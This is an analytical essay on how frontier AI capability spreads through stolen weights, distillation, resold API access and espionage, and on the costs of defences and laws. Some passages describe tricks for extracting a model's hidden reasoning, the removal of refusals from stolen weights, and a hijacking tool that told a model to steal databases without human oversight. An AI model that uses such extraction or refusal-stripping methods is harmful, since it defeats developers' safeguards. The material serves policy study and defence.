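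If Alibaba and others distilled American models, training their own on the answers, on the scale Anthropic alleges, the free models are partly a product of that copying. Stopping it would widen the lag and make stolen weights more valuable. The weights may also provide abilities that distillation can't. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's model was the best open one for hacking when AISI and CAISI tested it, but was far behind the American leaders at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The article suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense, since a distiller can't copy answers that the original model refuses to give, while a thief with the weights could remove the refusals and get those answers.

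A rival can also use stolen weights to build its next model. It can generate as many answers as its chips allow, with the complete chain of thought and the probability of every token, which API customers don't normally get, and nobody can close its account. It could also train the stolen model further instead of starting from scratch. This is the best reason for a company to want the weights, because one with the chips and skill to do it might turn a few months' lead into a lasting improvement in its own models. However, the stolen files don't contain the training methods, so the company would have to make the next advance itself.

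Remler states that Chinese rules from 2023 give the authorities access to the weights of models made in China, and that a 2017 law obliges companies to cooperate with intelligence work. Unlike other actors, the Chinese state can therefore use the best Chinese models, including ones that nobody outside their developers has seen. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos thinks it quite possible that these unseen models are very good, while the chief executive of an AI company replies that China lacks the chips and data to compete at the top. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months. If the unseen Chinese models are better than the public ones, China gains less from stealing an American model than public tests suggest.

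Remler objects to counting months at all, because a model that can run a hacking campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. That is a good reason to worry about open models, but the value of a theft still depends on how much better the stolen model is than what the thief already had. The improvement probably isn't worth the trouble for most criminals, but it could be for an intelligence service preparing for a crisis or a company that can build on the weights.

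### Would a thief keep the weights secret?

A state that stole a leading model would have good reasons to guard it. The state's advantage would shrink if rivals had the model too, and a public copy would alert the developer, which could then look for the intruder. A foreign government or criminal group could also use the model against the state that stole it.

But the state might want its companies to benefit as well. It could give them the model's answers to train on and keep the weights to itself, and outsiders would struggle to tell the result from ordinary distillation. It could also publish the weights to ruin the developer's business. That seems unlikely while the model is still useful for spying, though the state would lose less by publishing once free models had nearly caught up.

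Intelligence agencies sometimes lose control of their hacking tools. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the American National Security Agency (NSA). It tried to auction the rest, attracted little money, and in April 2017 released the most powerful ones for free. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya, an attack in June that did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

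Some of the tools had spread even before the leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of them since March 2016, and suggested that the group had rebuilt them after seeing the NSA use them. A stolen model wouldn't spread this way, because the target of an attack doesn't see the weights of the model behind it.

Weights would also be harder to use than EternalBlue, which was small and ran on an ordinary computer. North Korea might obtain sixteen suitable chips, but most criminals would have to wait for a hosting company to offer the model or for someone to compress it. But while an update can close the security hole that a hacking tool uses, a leaked model becomes less important only as free models overtake it.

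The risk of an accidental leak grows with the number of places that hold a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of a leak is then 2 per cent with one holder and about 18 per cent with ten. A state that kept the weights in one secret facility would run a much smaller risk than one that handed them to several companies and military units. A leak would do the most harm in the first few months, when the stolen model is furthest ahead of anything people can download.

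## Why does nobody know how much capability spreads this way?

Outsiders probably couldn't tell if a foreign government were running a stolen copy of a leading model today. The other routes leave more traces, but most are in the private records of companies, which choose what to publish.

### What hides each route

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep serving customers and learns of the theft only if its monitoring catches the copying or the copy turns up somewhere else. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, a study of spying on American companies, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) note that years sometimes pass between the first compromise and the end of the spying, which is their best guess at when the victim found out.

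Victims who do notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the break-in to its staff forum. *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis, 2026) says that companies fear setting off a criminal investigation or a regulator's penalty. The silence can continue even after a case becomes public. In a later draft, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) used software to compare earnings calls at companies that had lost secrets with calls at companies where the attempted theft had failed. They tested more than 16,000 features of what executives and analysts said and found only two differences, one of which was the use of the word "while".

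A state that steals a model has obvious reasons to hide the theft, and a state that catches the thief may also say nothing, because going public would show the thief how to avoid being caught next time.

Proxies that resell access send students' homework and a distiller's questions through the same accounts, which hides who is using the model. Criminal forums show what people offer for sale, but rarely who bought it or whether it worked. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap for AI-assisted scams and fraud, where individual cases are well documented but little systematic data exists on how common they are.

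Open-weight models are the hardest to track because people can run them on their own machines. CBS News points out that Anthropic was able to discover that people had used Claude for work relevant to biological weapons partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Counts of known misuse will therefore make closely monitored models look worse than unmonitored ones.

### How much does silence prove?

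No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly confirmed, which is some evidence that such thefts are rare. The following illustration uses assumed numbers to show how weak that evidence may be.

Suppose that five companies have each held a leading model for three years, or 15 company-years in total, without a publicly confirmed theft. If each company has the same chance *p* per year of a theft that becomes public, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^15. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 18 per cent and smaller when *p* is higher, so 18 per cent is the 95 per cent upper limit on *p*.

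But this limit applies only to thefts that become public. If a share *s* of all thefts become public, the limit on the yearly chance of any theft is 18 per cent divided by *s*.

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper limit on the yearly chance of a theft |
|---|---|
| All | 18% |
| Half | 36% |
| A quarter | 72% |
| One in ten | None |

In the last row, even if every company lost its weights every year, there would still be a 21 per cent chance of 15 company-years passing with no publicly known theft. The lack of public cases is therefore consistent with any annual theft rate from zero to 100 per cent. Nobody knows what share of thefts become public, but many of RAND's national security experts had seen few major state operations do so. If that applies to AI companies, the last row may be the most realistic for states.

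Delays in disclosure weaken the evidence further. If a theft takes two years to become public, only thefts from the first of the three years could be known by now. That leaves five useful company-years and raises the limit to 45 per cent, even if every theft eventually becomes public.

The lack of publicly known thefts is still some evidence against very frequent theft. Assuming one theft in ten becomes public, we would be about five times as likely to see no public cases if there were no thefts as if every company suffered one every year. But if each company had a 20 per cent chance of a theft each year, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of seeing no public cases. Someone who already suspected occasional thefts therefore has little reason to change their mind.

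### Who produces the evidence?

An AI company has an incentive to report distillation but to keep quiet about stolen weights. Reporting distillation presents the company as the victim of a foreign rival and strengthens its case for government protection. If it reports stolen weights, it admits that its security failed and could lose customers and government contracts. The public record would therefore probably contain many accusations of distillation and hardly any reports of stolen weights, even if both were common.

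Companies also control what outsiders can check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who let outside assessors see non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Anthropic decides which of its figures outsiders see, though this doesn't make its accusations false.

Security vendors earn more when customers feel threatened, and they mainly see attacks on their own customers and decoys. In 2011 Dmitri Alperovitch, who worked at McAfee and co-founded CrowdStrike that year, divided the world's 2,000 largest companies into those that knew they had been compromised and "those that don't yet know". Kao and Tadepalli quote this and call it a staggering claim. It is also impossible to refute, because a company that searches its network and finds nothing would still be counted in the second group.

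Vendors can also collect good evidence that answers only part of the question. Symantec's decoy server captured the full instructions of the hijacking tool described earlier. According to Help Net Security, the operators instructed the model to look for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators wanted but not how often the tool succeeded elsewhere.

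Intelligence agencies may have the best evidence, such as intercepted messages, but publishing it could expose their sources. Readers therefore cannot check the agencies' conclusions, such as that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of distillation. The agencies also work for a government that is competing with China.

Accusers' own wording is often more careful than later accounts of it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that the joint advisory calls distillation itself a legitimate technique. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its machine-written summary refers to "industrial-scale theft" and states that this violates intellectual property rights, a question the courts haven't settled. Someone who counts such entries may be counting accusations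 as findings.

The accused companies hold records that could settle much of the argument, including records of what they trained on, but they have little to gain by opening them. The records could reveal other problems, such as copyrighted books or smuggled chips, and even an innocent company wouldn't want to show its methods to competitors. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy responded to the accusations with a statement too general to test, that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

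### Accounts, exchanges and tokens

AI companies count accounts and exchanges, the American agencies count tokens, and forum researchers count listings, because that is what each can see. These counts can support opposite conclusions, as they do in Anthropic's two accusations against Alibaba.

| Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | About 640,000 |
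| May to July | More than 3,500 | About 1.6 million |

The number of accounts in the alleged campaign fell by more than four fifths between the two periods, while daily exchanges more than doubled. Alibaba might have moved to fewer, busier accounts, or Anthropic might have changed how it identifies them. Readers can't tell from either column whether Alibaba's models improved more in the second period.

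Token counts measure the amount of text more directly, but the agencies' "billions of tokens", as eSecurity Planet reports it, could mean two billion or 900 billion. The content matters too, since a thousand tokens of a difficult proof may improve a student model more than a million tokens of small talk. And some of the text may never have been used in training.

Counting incidents is even cruder. The OECD entry treats the whole advisory, which covers six companies and almost two years of alleged activity, as a single event, and another database could count one stolen password the same way.

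The capability gained is the difference between what the recipient can do now and what it could have done otherwise. Measuring it would mean comparing test scores or completed tasks with and without the copied material. Nobody can calculate that difference from the number of accounts, exchanges, tokens or listings without knowing what the recipient kept, how it used the material and how good its own model already was.

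### What made the rival better?

Suppose a Chinese company's model improves sharply at programming within six months. The company might have distilled Claude or obtained stolen code. Or it might have read published research, hired experienced engineers, bought more chips or had a good idea of its own. It could easily have done several of these.

Hiring is especially easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in security logs. Kao and Tadepalli mention that the American chemical industry caught up in the nineteenth century partly by hiring German chemists, who brought trade secrets with them.

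The causes can also strengthen one another. In this invented example, a company improves its base model and also trains it on an American model's answers:

| Score on a programming test | Without the American answers | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 50 | 53 |
| Better base model | 55 | 65 |

The total gain is 15 points. The American answers add three points to the old model but ten to the better one, so distillation's share of the gain depends on which change one counts first, and even perfect records wouldn't settle it. Someone with those records could say that the final model would be ten points worse without the answers, but only if somebody had also trained a version without them.

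Public claims about copying often don't account for what would have happened without it. Just Security cites Anthropic's 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to support its statement that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That modest claim may well be true, but the totals show only that somebody collected answers. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in April, saying that such campaigns enable foreign companies to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. To support this, he would need to know what the same models would have cost without the campaigns.

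Research on older kinds of espionage has run into the same problem. Kao and Tadepalli could estimate the harm to victims, whose revenue fell by about 40 per cent relative to other firms in the industry within five years of a successful theft, but didn't fall after failed attempts. They couldn't estimate the gains to the thieves because they usually couldn't identify a company that had benefited. They looked at Chinese exports instead, but these had risen even in industries where the espionage had failed, so a rise after a theft is weak evidence that the theft caused it. Such figures are also unsettled, as their estimate of the loss in American exports fell from 60 per cent in the 2025 draft to 40 per cent in the next one.

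*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured what one country gained from industrial espionage, and found that spying had significantly narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany. But Glitz and Meyersson had records of what the East German spies had sent home, which became available only after the state collapsed.

### Can a model's behaviour show where it came from?

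Since training records are secret, people look for signs of copying in the model itself. Such a sign is strong evidence if it is common in copies and rare in other models.

A model's claim to be a different model is weak evidence of distillation. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. This could have come from deliberate distillation or from ChatGPT conversations on web pages in the training data. A year earlier, Google's Gemini had sometimes claimed, when answering questions in Chinese, to be a chatbot made by Baidu, and few people would conclude that Google had needed to copy Baidu. A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled, because a distiller can replace "ChatGPT" throughout the training data in seconds.

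Similar phrasing and opinions have the same weakness, but an unusual shared detail is much better evidence. In 2024, a group of Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, which turned out to resemble MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese company and Tsinghua University. The Chinese developers had trained their model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using images they had labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made the same mistakes. Two of the students apologised and withdrew it.

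Developers can also plant such a detail. In one form of *text watermark*, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green ones. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of this preference. Suppose a suspected copy writes 10,000 tokens and 5,200 are green. Chance alone would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the count is four standard deviations too high. If the tokens were independent, an excess at least this large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

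Such a result would be good evidence that the teacher's answers had reached the student. But they might have arrived through public web pages, and the result wouldn't show how much they had improved the student. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's test unless the developer shared the key.

Comparing weights can provide stronger evidence that a model was stolen or relabelled. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have largely unrelated weights, whereas a copy usually stays close to the original even after some further training. The results can still be contested, as in July 2025, when an anonymous group claimed that a Huawei model's weights were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen and Huawei denied copying it. That comparison was possible because anyone could download both models, but investigators can't make one when a rival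 keeps its weights private.

Investigators who can see only a model's answers face a limit described in guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The two companies recommend cryptographic signatures, which prove that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released. Signatures protect honest users, but a thief has no reason to keep them.

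### What past espionage can add

When direct evidence is poor, it makes sense to ask how often similar things have happened. But several catalogues of espionage give widely different totals.

Kao and Tadepalli list 164 attempts between 1995 and 2024 to steal American companies' economic secrets for foreign benefit. A survey by the think tank CSIS lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. In testimony to Congress, Jensen (2023) counted 90 Chinese cyber-espionage campaigns over a similar period. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, as saying the bureau opened a new case against Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours.

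| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kao and Tadepalli | 164 | Attempted thefts of company secrets, 129 of them attributed to China |
| CSIS | 224 | Reported Chinese espionage of many kinds |
| Jensen | 90 | Chinese hacking campaigns |
| House Homeland Security Committee | About 730 a year | New FBI investigations, whatever their outcome |

CSIS leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese ones. Including them would make its total more than six times as large.

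Heiding and Inglis report over 300 serious cases in three decades in which Chinese hackers or spies took American companies' secrets, while Kao and Tadepalli list 164 cases for the same period. Both figures probably come from the same dataset, because Heiding and Inglis credit researchers at Harvard and Berkeley, where Kao and Tadepalli respectively work, and Kao and Tadepalli thank Heiding for feedback. But the drafts of Kao and Tadepalli's paper dated just before and just after Heiding and Inglis's essay both have 164 cases. Heiding and Inglis also write that the United States failed to protect its assets in every incident, whereas Kao and Tadepalli classify 38 of the attempts as unsuccessful. Until someone explains the difference, 164 is the safer figure because the method behind it is public.

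Kao and Tadepalli call their dataset "only the tip of the iceberg". It misses the best-hidden thefts and the attempts that companies quietly blocked, so it can't provide an AI company's yearly chance of theft, and its 77 per cent success rate doesn't measure a spy's chance of success.

The catalogue is more useful for showing who gets targeted. Semiconductor firms were the most frequent targets, and in over half the cases the victim was among the three largest listed companies in its narrow industry. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that pattern well.

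The data on culprits needs more care. Kao and Tadepalli looked only for foreign espionage, so the 79 per cent they attribute to China isn't China's share of all corporate spying. They note that most corporate spying cases involve domestic competitors, and cite research that found prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act systematically biased against ethnically Chinese defendants. These defendants' share of those charged rose from 17 per cent in 1997–2008 to 52 per cent in 2009–2015, and part of that rise may reflect where investigators were looking.

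### Data that would help

Some thefts stay unknown because the companies that discover them don't tell anyone. Confidential reporting to the government would address this. Heiding and Inglis want to require AI companies to report incidents to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. They also recommend keeping incident responders separate from the police, as Singapore and Australia do, so that companies are less afraid to come forward. The definition of an incident also matters. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report that a spy had quietly copied them.

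Reports can't include thefts that nobody noticed. If companies noticed a third of thefts and reported all of those, 15 company-years without a report would put the upper limit in the earlier example at 54 per cent. If they noticed two thirds, the limit would be 27 per cent, so better detection would improve the statistics as well as security.

Officials could also ask people inside the companies. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose regular government interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by specialists and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits that would cover the theft of models. Auditors could check whether a company's logs support its claims about distillation, though they would depend partly on what the company showed them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit.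 Only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company, and they say the top two aren't yet feasible.

For resold access, researchers could repeat the test purchases with a larger, random sample of sellers. In the bigger of the two existing studies, 11 of 20 sellers passed the first round. Even if those 20 had been chosen at random, the share of all sellers who would pass could be from about a third to three quarters. With 200 sellers and the same pass rate, the range would be 48 to 62 per cent. Repeating the purchases every few months would show whether the trade was changing.

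AI companies could pool their records of suspicious accounts. If a distiller splits its questions among Claude, GPT and Gemini, each company sees what looks like a separate, smaller campaign. When a company bans the accounts, the traffic disappears, and the company doesn't know whether it has moved to a competitor. Matching payment details and network addresses across companies would reduce double counting and show where banned users go. It would also give a better estimate of how much a distiller had collected in total, but the effect on the distiller's model would remain unknown without its training records.

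## What can companies and governments do to slow the spread, and at what cost?

AI companies have acted mostly against distillation and resold access, because both pass through the companies' servers. The companies decide who may open an account, what the model shows and when to cut someone off. Each restriction also affects honest customers, who far outnumber the distillers.

### Checking who the customers are

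A company can ask customers for an identity document before opening an account. OpenAI began doing this in 2025 for API access to some of its most advanced models, and let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under this rule, a proxy network with 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic described in February, would need 20,000 documents. Resellers already buy foreign phone numbers in bulk and could buy or borrow identities too, but that would raise their costs.

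An identity check doesn't stop LLMjacking, because the thief uses the account of a business that has already passed it. The business can protect itself better by using keys that expire within hours, which are worth little to a thief. It can also set a hard spending limit. A limit of $5,000 can prevent a bill that might have reached $1 million, but it may also shut down the business's own service on an unusually busy day.

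A single request from a distiller can look ordinary, so AI companies also search for patterns across accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French article about the defences Anthropic announced in October 2026, lists repeated requests, similar wording, payment methods and message timing among the clues. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after a campaign began. But in the campaigns Anthropic described in February, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security.

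A distiller banned by one company may simply move to another. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore want AI developers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell API access to share what they observe, according to MBT Magazine's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The aggregators matter because some strip out the data that would identify the original customer. But if companies copy one another's blocklists, a customer whom one company wrongly suspects could lose access to every leading model. Competitors that exchange customers' payment details also need rules on how else they may use that data.

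### Hiding the reasoning

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how well hiding the chain of thought and other changes to a teacher's answers protect against distillation, using two small Qwen models. Paraphrasing the answers had almost no effect on the student. Replacing 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.2 to 7.6 out of 10, but hardly affected its maths or programming. Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, cutting the student's score on a set of maths problems from 68 per cent with full answers to 31 per cent. The student still wrote code just as well, because a finished program already shows most of the reasoning behind it.

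The maths result may exaggerate the protection. Qwen's developers had reported that the student model scored about 75 per cent on similar problems before any of this training, so it seems to have learned no maths from the teacher even when nothing was hidden. Training on answers alone may simply have taught it to stop working through problems.

Keeping the reasoning hidden is also difficult. A model needs its earlier reasoning during a long task, so the API may give the customer's software a sealed copy to send back with the next message. A distiller can try moving that copy to a different conversation, or giving it to an older model with weaker protections and asking the model to read it out.

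Anthropic has tried to block these tricks. According to KultureGeek, API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and older models can't read the newer models' reasoning. Two filters also screen for attempts to make the model reveal its reasoning, for example by having it translate that reasoning into another language.

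Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting a drop of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data distillers harvest. The drop is measured in reasoning tokens extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. No outsider has audited the figure, and it can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to notice or data that distillers now collect from other companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system.

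Even a 99 per cent cut might leave a useful amount. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's percentage counts reasoning tokens and not exchanges.)

Some evidence from China suggests that the defences are having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One unnamed source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the GLM-5.4 that Z.AI released that same week, and a project of that size can easily run late for other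 reasons.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvements in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. This is a more direct accusation of taking hidden material than most earlier ones, but outsiders can't check it either.

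Anthropic says it turned away revenue from trillions of tokens to defend its models. It also reports that its filters wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate use, but if distillation is rare, honest customers could still account for a large share of the requests flagged. Suppose that one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt, and that the filters catch all of those and wrongly block 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, they would block 1,000 from distillers and about 1,000 from honest customers. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive, so a few honest customers may pay for answers they never receive.

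### Altering answers in secret

The joint advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", because a distiller that doesn't notice it is getting slightly worse answers wastes money and may damage its own model. A banned distiller knows it has to open new accounts. CyberInsider reports that the advice is for cases where the company is highly confident, and that distillers already check for degraded answers.

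One published method, *antidistillation sampling*, nudges the model being copied (the teacher) towards words that should make a model trained on them (the student) perform worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined a setting in which the student's accuracy fell by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent. Few paying customers would accept a model that got a fifth fewer answers right, so a company could use the method at that strength only on people it suspected of copying.

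Distillers can also repair much of the damage. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training made the student considerably more accurate. Libon and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A real one could ask again or throw out bad answers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) let the student give more weight to the answers it could learn most from, and found the defences much less effective than earlier tests had suggested. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that alters the style of the answers. Ordinary paraphrasing software didn't remove the changes, but thorough rewriting by a language model did.

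Some companies already use milder forms of deception. Leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code showed that the API could add descriptions of made-up tools to its instructions. A student model trained on the recorded traffic might learn to call tools that don't exist, while an ordinary programmer probably wouldn't notice anything.

The Next Web objects to secretly giving suspected accounts worse answers because every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets them "with no way to know". A wrongly banned customer finds out and can appeal, but one who receives subtly faulty code may put it into a product. People who use resold accounts, including students and researchers whom the companies refuse to serve directly, are especially likely to come under suspicion, and altered answers could spoil their results. The practice would also make resellers harder to test, because even an honest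 reseller could pass on altered answers.

The agencies suggest informing legitimate researchers, but a company would first have to identify them, and it already has trouble telling distillers from other customers. A determined distiller can easily clean up the data, so the likely benefit seems too small to justify deceiving customers. If a company is confident enough that an account belongs to a distiller to corrupt its answers, it can close the account instead.

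### Vetting employees

None of these measures stops an engineer who is allowed to open the files. A company can vet people before hiring them and limit what each employee can access.

Vetting has to find a few spies among thousands of honest people. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are spies, and that a check catches four of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 104 people, 100 of them innocent. If the investigators treat a Chinese birthplace or relatives in China as a warning sign, most of those 100 innocent people will be Chinese. The industry can't easily do without Chinese researchers, who make up a large share of the top AI specialists in the United States.

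American law also generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that require a security clearance. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its checks for complying with export controls had discriminated against non-citizens.

Suspicion can drive away the people a company wants to keep. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that led to several failed cases against academics. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in America for *Caught in the Crossfire*, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but it would be a serious loss if even a small share of these scientists left. In the 1950s the United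 States took away the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance because it suspected him of communism. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

Companies can reduce the risk of theft by limiting how many people can copy the weights, without having to guess which employees are loyal. If each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying the weights for an outsider in a given year, a company that gives 1,000 people access faces a 63 per cent chance of theft that year. With 50 people, the chance is 5 per cent. Requiring a second person to approve every copy reduces the risk further, because the thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

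Limiting access to a model's weights slows research, since engineers often need the weights to find out why a model is misbehaving. Access limits also protect know-how less well than they protect weights, because researchers have to discuss what they know to work together. The most sensible approach is to first cut the number of people with access to the weights, then vet those who remain, wherever they were born. Wrongly suspecting someone then does less harm, because the company could move them to other work without dismissing them.

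### The law in December 2026

American law is clearer about punishing theft than about preventing it. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years in prison and trade secret theft up to ten, but espionage is harder to prove, as the Linwei Ding case showed.

Nobody appears to have faced criminal charges in the United States for distilling a model. Just Security considers anti-hacking charges a better fit than trade-secret charges when distillers used false credentials, but notes that an indictment of someone in China would be hard to enforce. The House bill against distillation passed committee in April but doesn't seem to have become law.

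In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries. No replacement covering weights seems to have followed.

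A spy wouldn't have applied for a licence anyway. The rule could have helped mainly by limiting where companies kept their own copies, and withdrawing it left the protection of weights to state and foreign law:

| Law or code | Status | What it requires for weights | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | 15 days, but for stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury |
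| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop and take suitable measures | 5 days for a serious breach, including stolen weights |

California lets each company choose how well to protect its models and can fine it up to $1 million for not following its own plan. A company could therefore follow its published plan and still be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its models.

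The European code is more specific. Signatories agree to register the devices that hold unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and check the backgrounds of people who could gain access to them, or to take equivalent measures. Signing is one way for a company to show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. Meta refused to sign, but still has to meet the requirement for any model it covers.

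None of these laws requires a company to reach a particular RAND security level. Their most useful difference is in reporting. A developer that discovers a quiet theft by a spy would have to tell the European authorities under the code, but would not have to tell California's.

### From NSTM-4 to limits on chips

Washington has done more about distillation. Michael Kratsios made the White House's April 2026 accusation in memorandum NSTM-4. According to Uren's (2026) Lawfare column, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, the administration promised to share information about attacks with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the attackers to account.

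Uren calls these steps reasonable but doubts they will stop anyone. He thinks they resemble the measures that failed to prevent 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and that access to leading models is valuable enough for Chinese companies to work around the new steps. He mainly objects that the memorandum left out limits on chips, which he considers America's most effective tool. He suspects this was to avoid disrupting a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

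For several months, the response was mostly the kind of diplomacy and advice Uren had expected. The State Department complained formally to Beijing, and Commerce Department officials raised the issue at the July talks in Chengdu. On 23 July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation that amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times. The joint advisory came out in September, and China's commerce ministry rejected it the next day, eSecurity Planet reports.

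By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any company on its *Entity List* over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and there has been no sign of such a listing since. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Many people had expected the department to add Chinese developers.

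In November the government did restrict access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres outside China, which let them use restricted Nvidia chips without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, certain overseas data centres need a licence to provide these companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Some operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the Commerce Department will consider each case separately. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to the same Reuters report.

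Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that defences against distillation soon slow smaller updates, which depend on further training with good examples. Limits on computing power hurt pretraining, which a company needs for an entirely new flagship model. Chan expects the American lead to grow in the near term, but he thinks the computing limits could make Chinese AI less vulnerable over time, as developers learn to train on Huawei's chips.

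The rule also costs companies outside China money. By late November, Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly cost of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. The timing fits a loss of Chinese demand, although rental prices also fall for other reasons.

### What should come first?

People who see the spread of AI capabilities as a problem disagree about which measure deserves the most effort, partly because each measure blocks a different route.

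Getting companies to SL5 would do the most to prevent theft of the weights, but it wouldn't prevent distillation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect themselves from hackers and insiders. RAND expected companies to need such help to reach SL5. However, a company that relied on the agencies to vet its staff would give them a say in whom it hired, and the public would pay to protect some very valuable private businesses.

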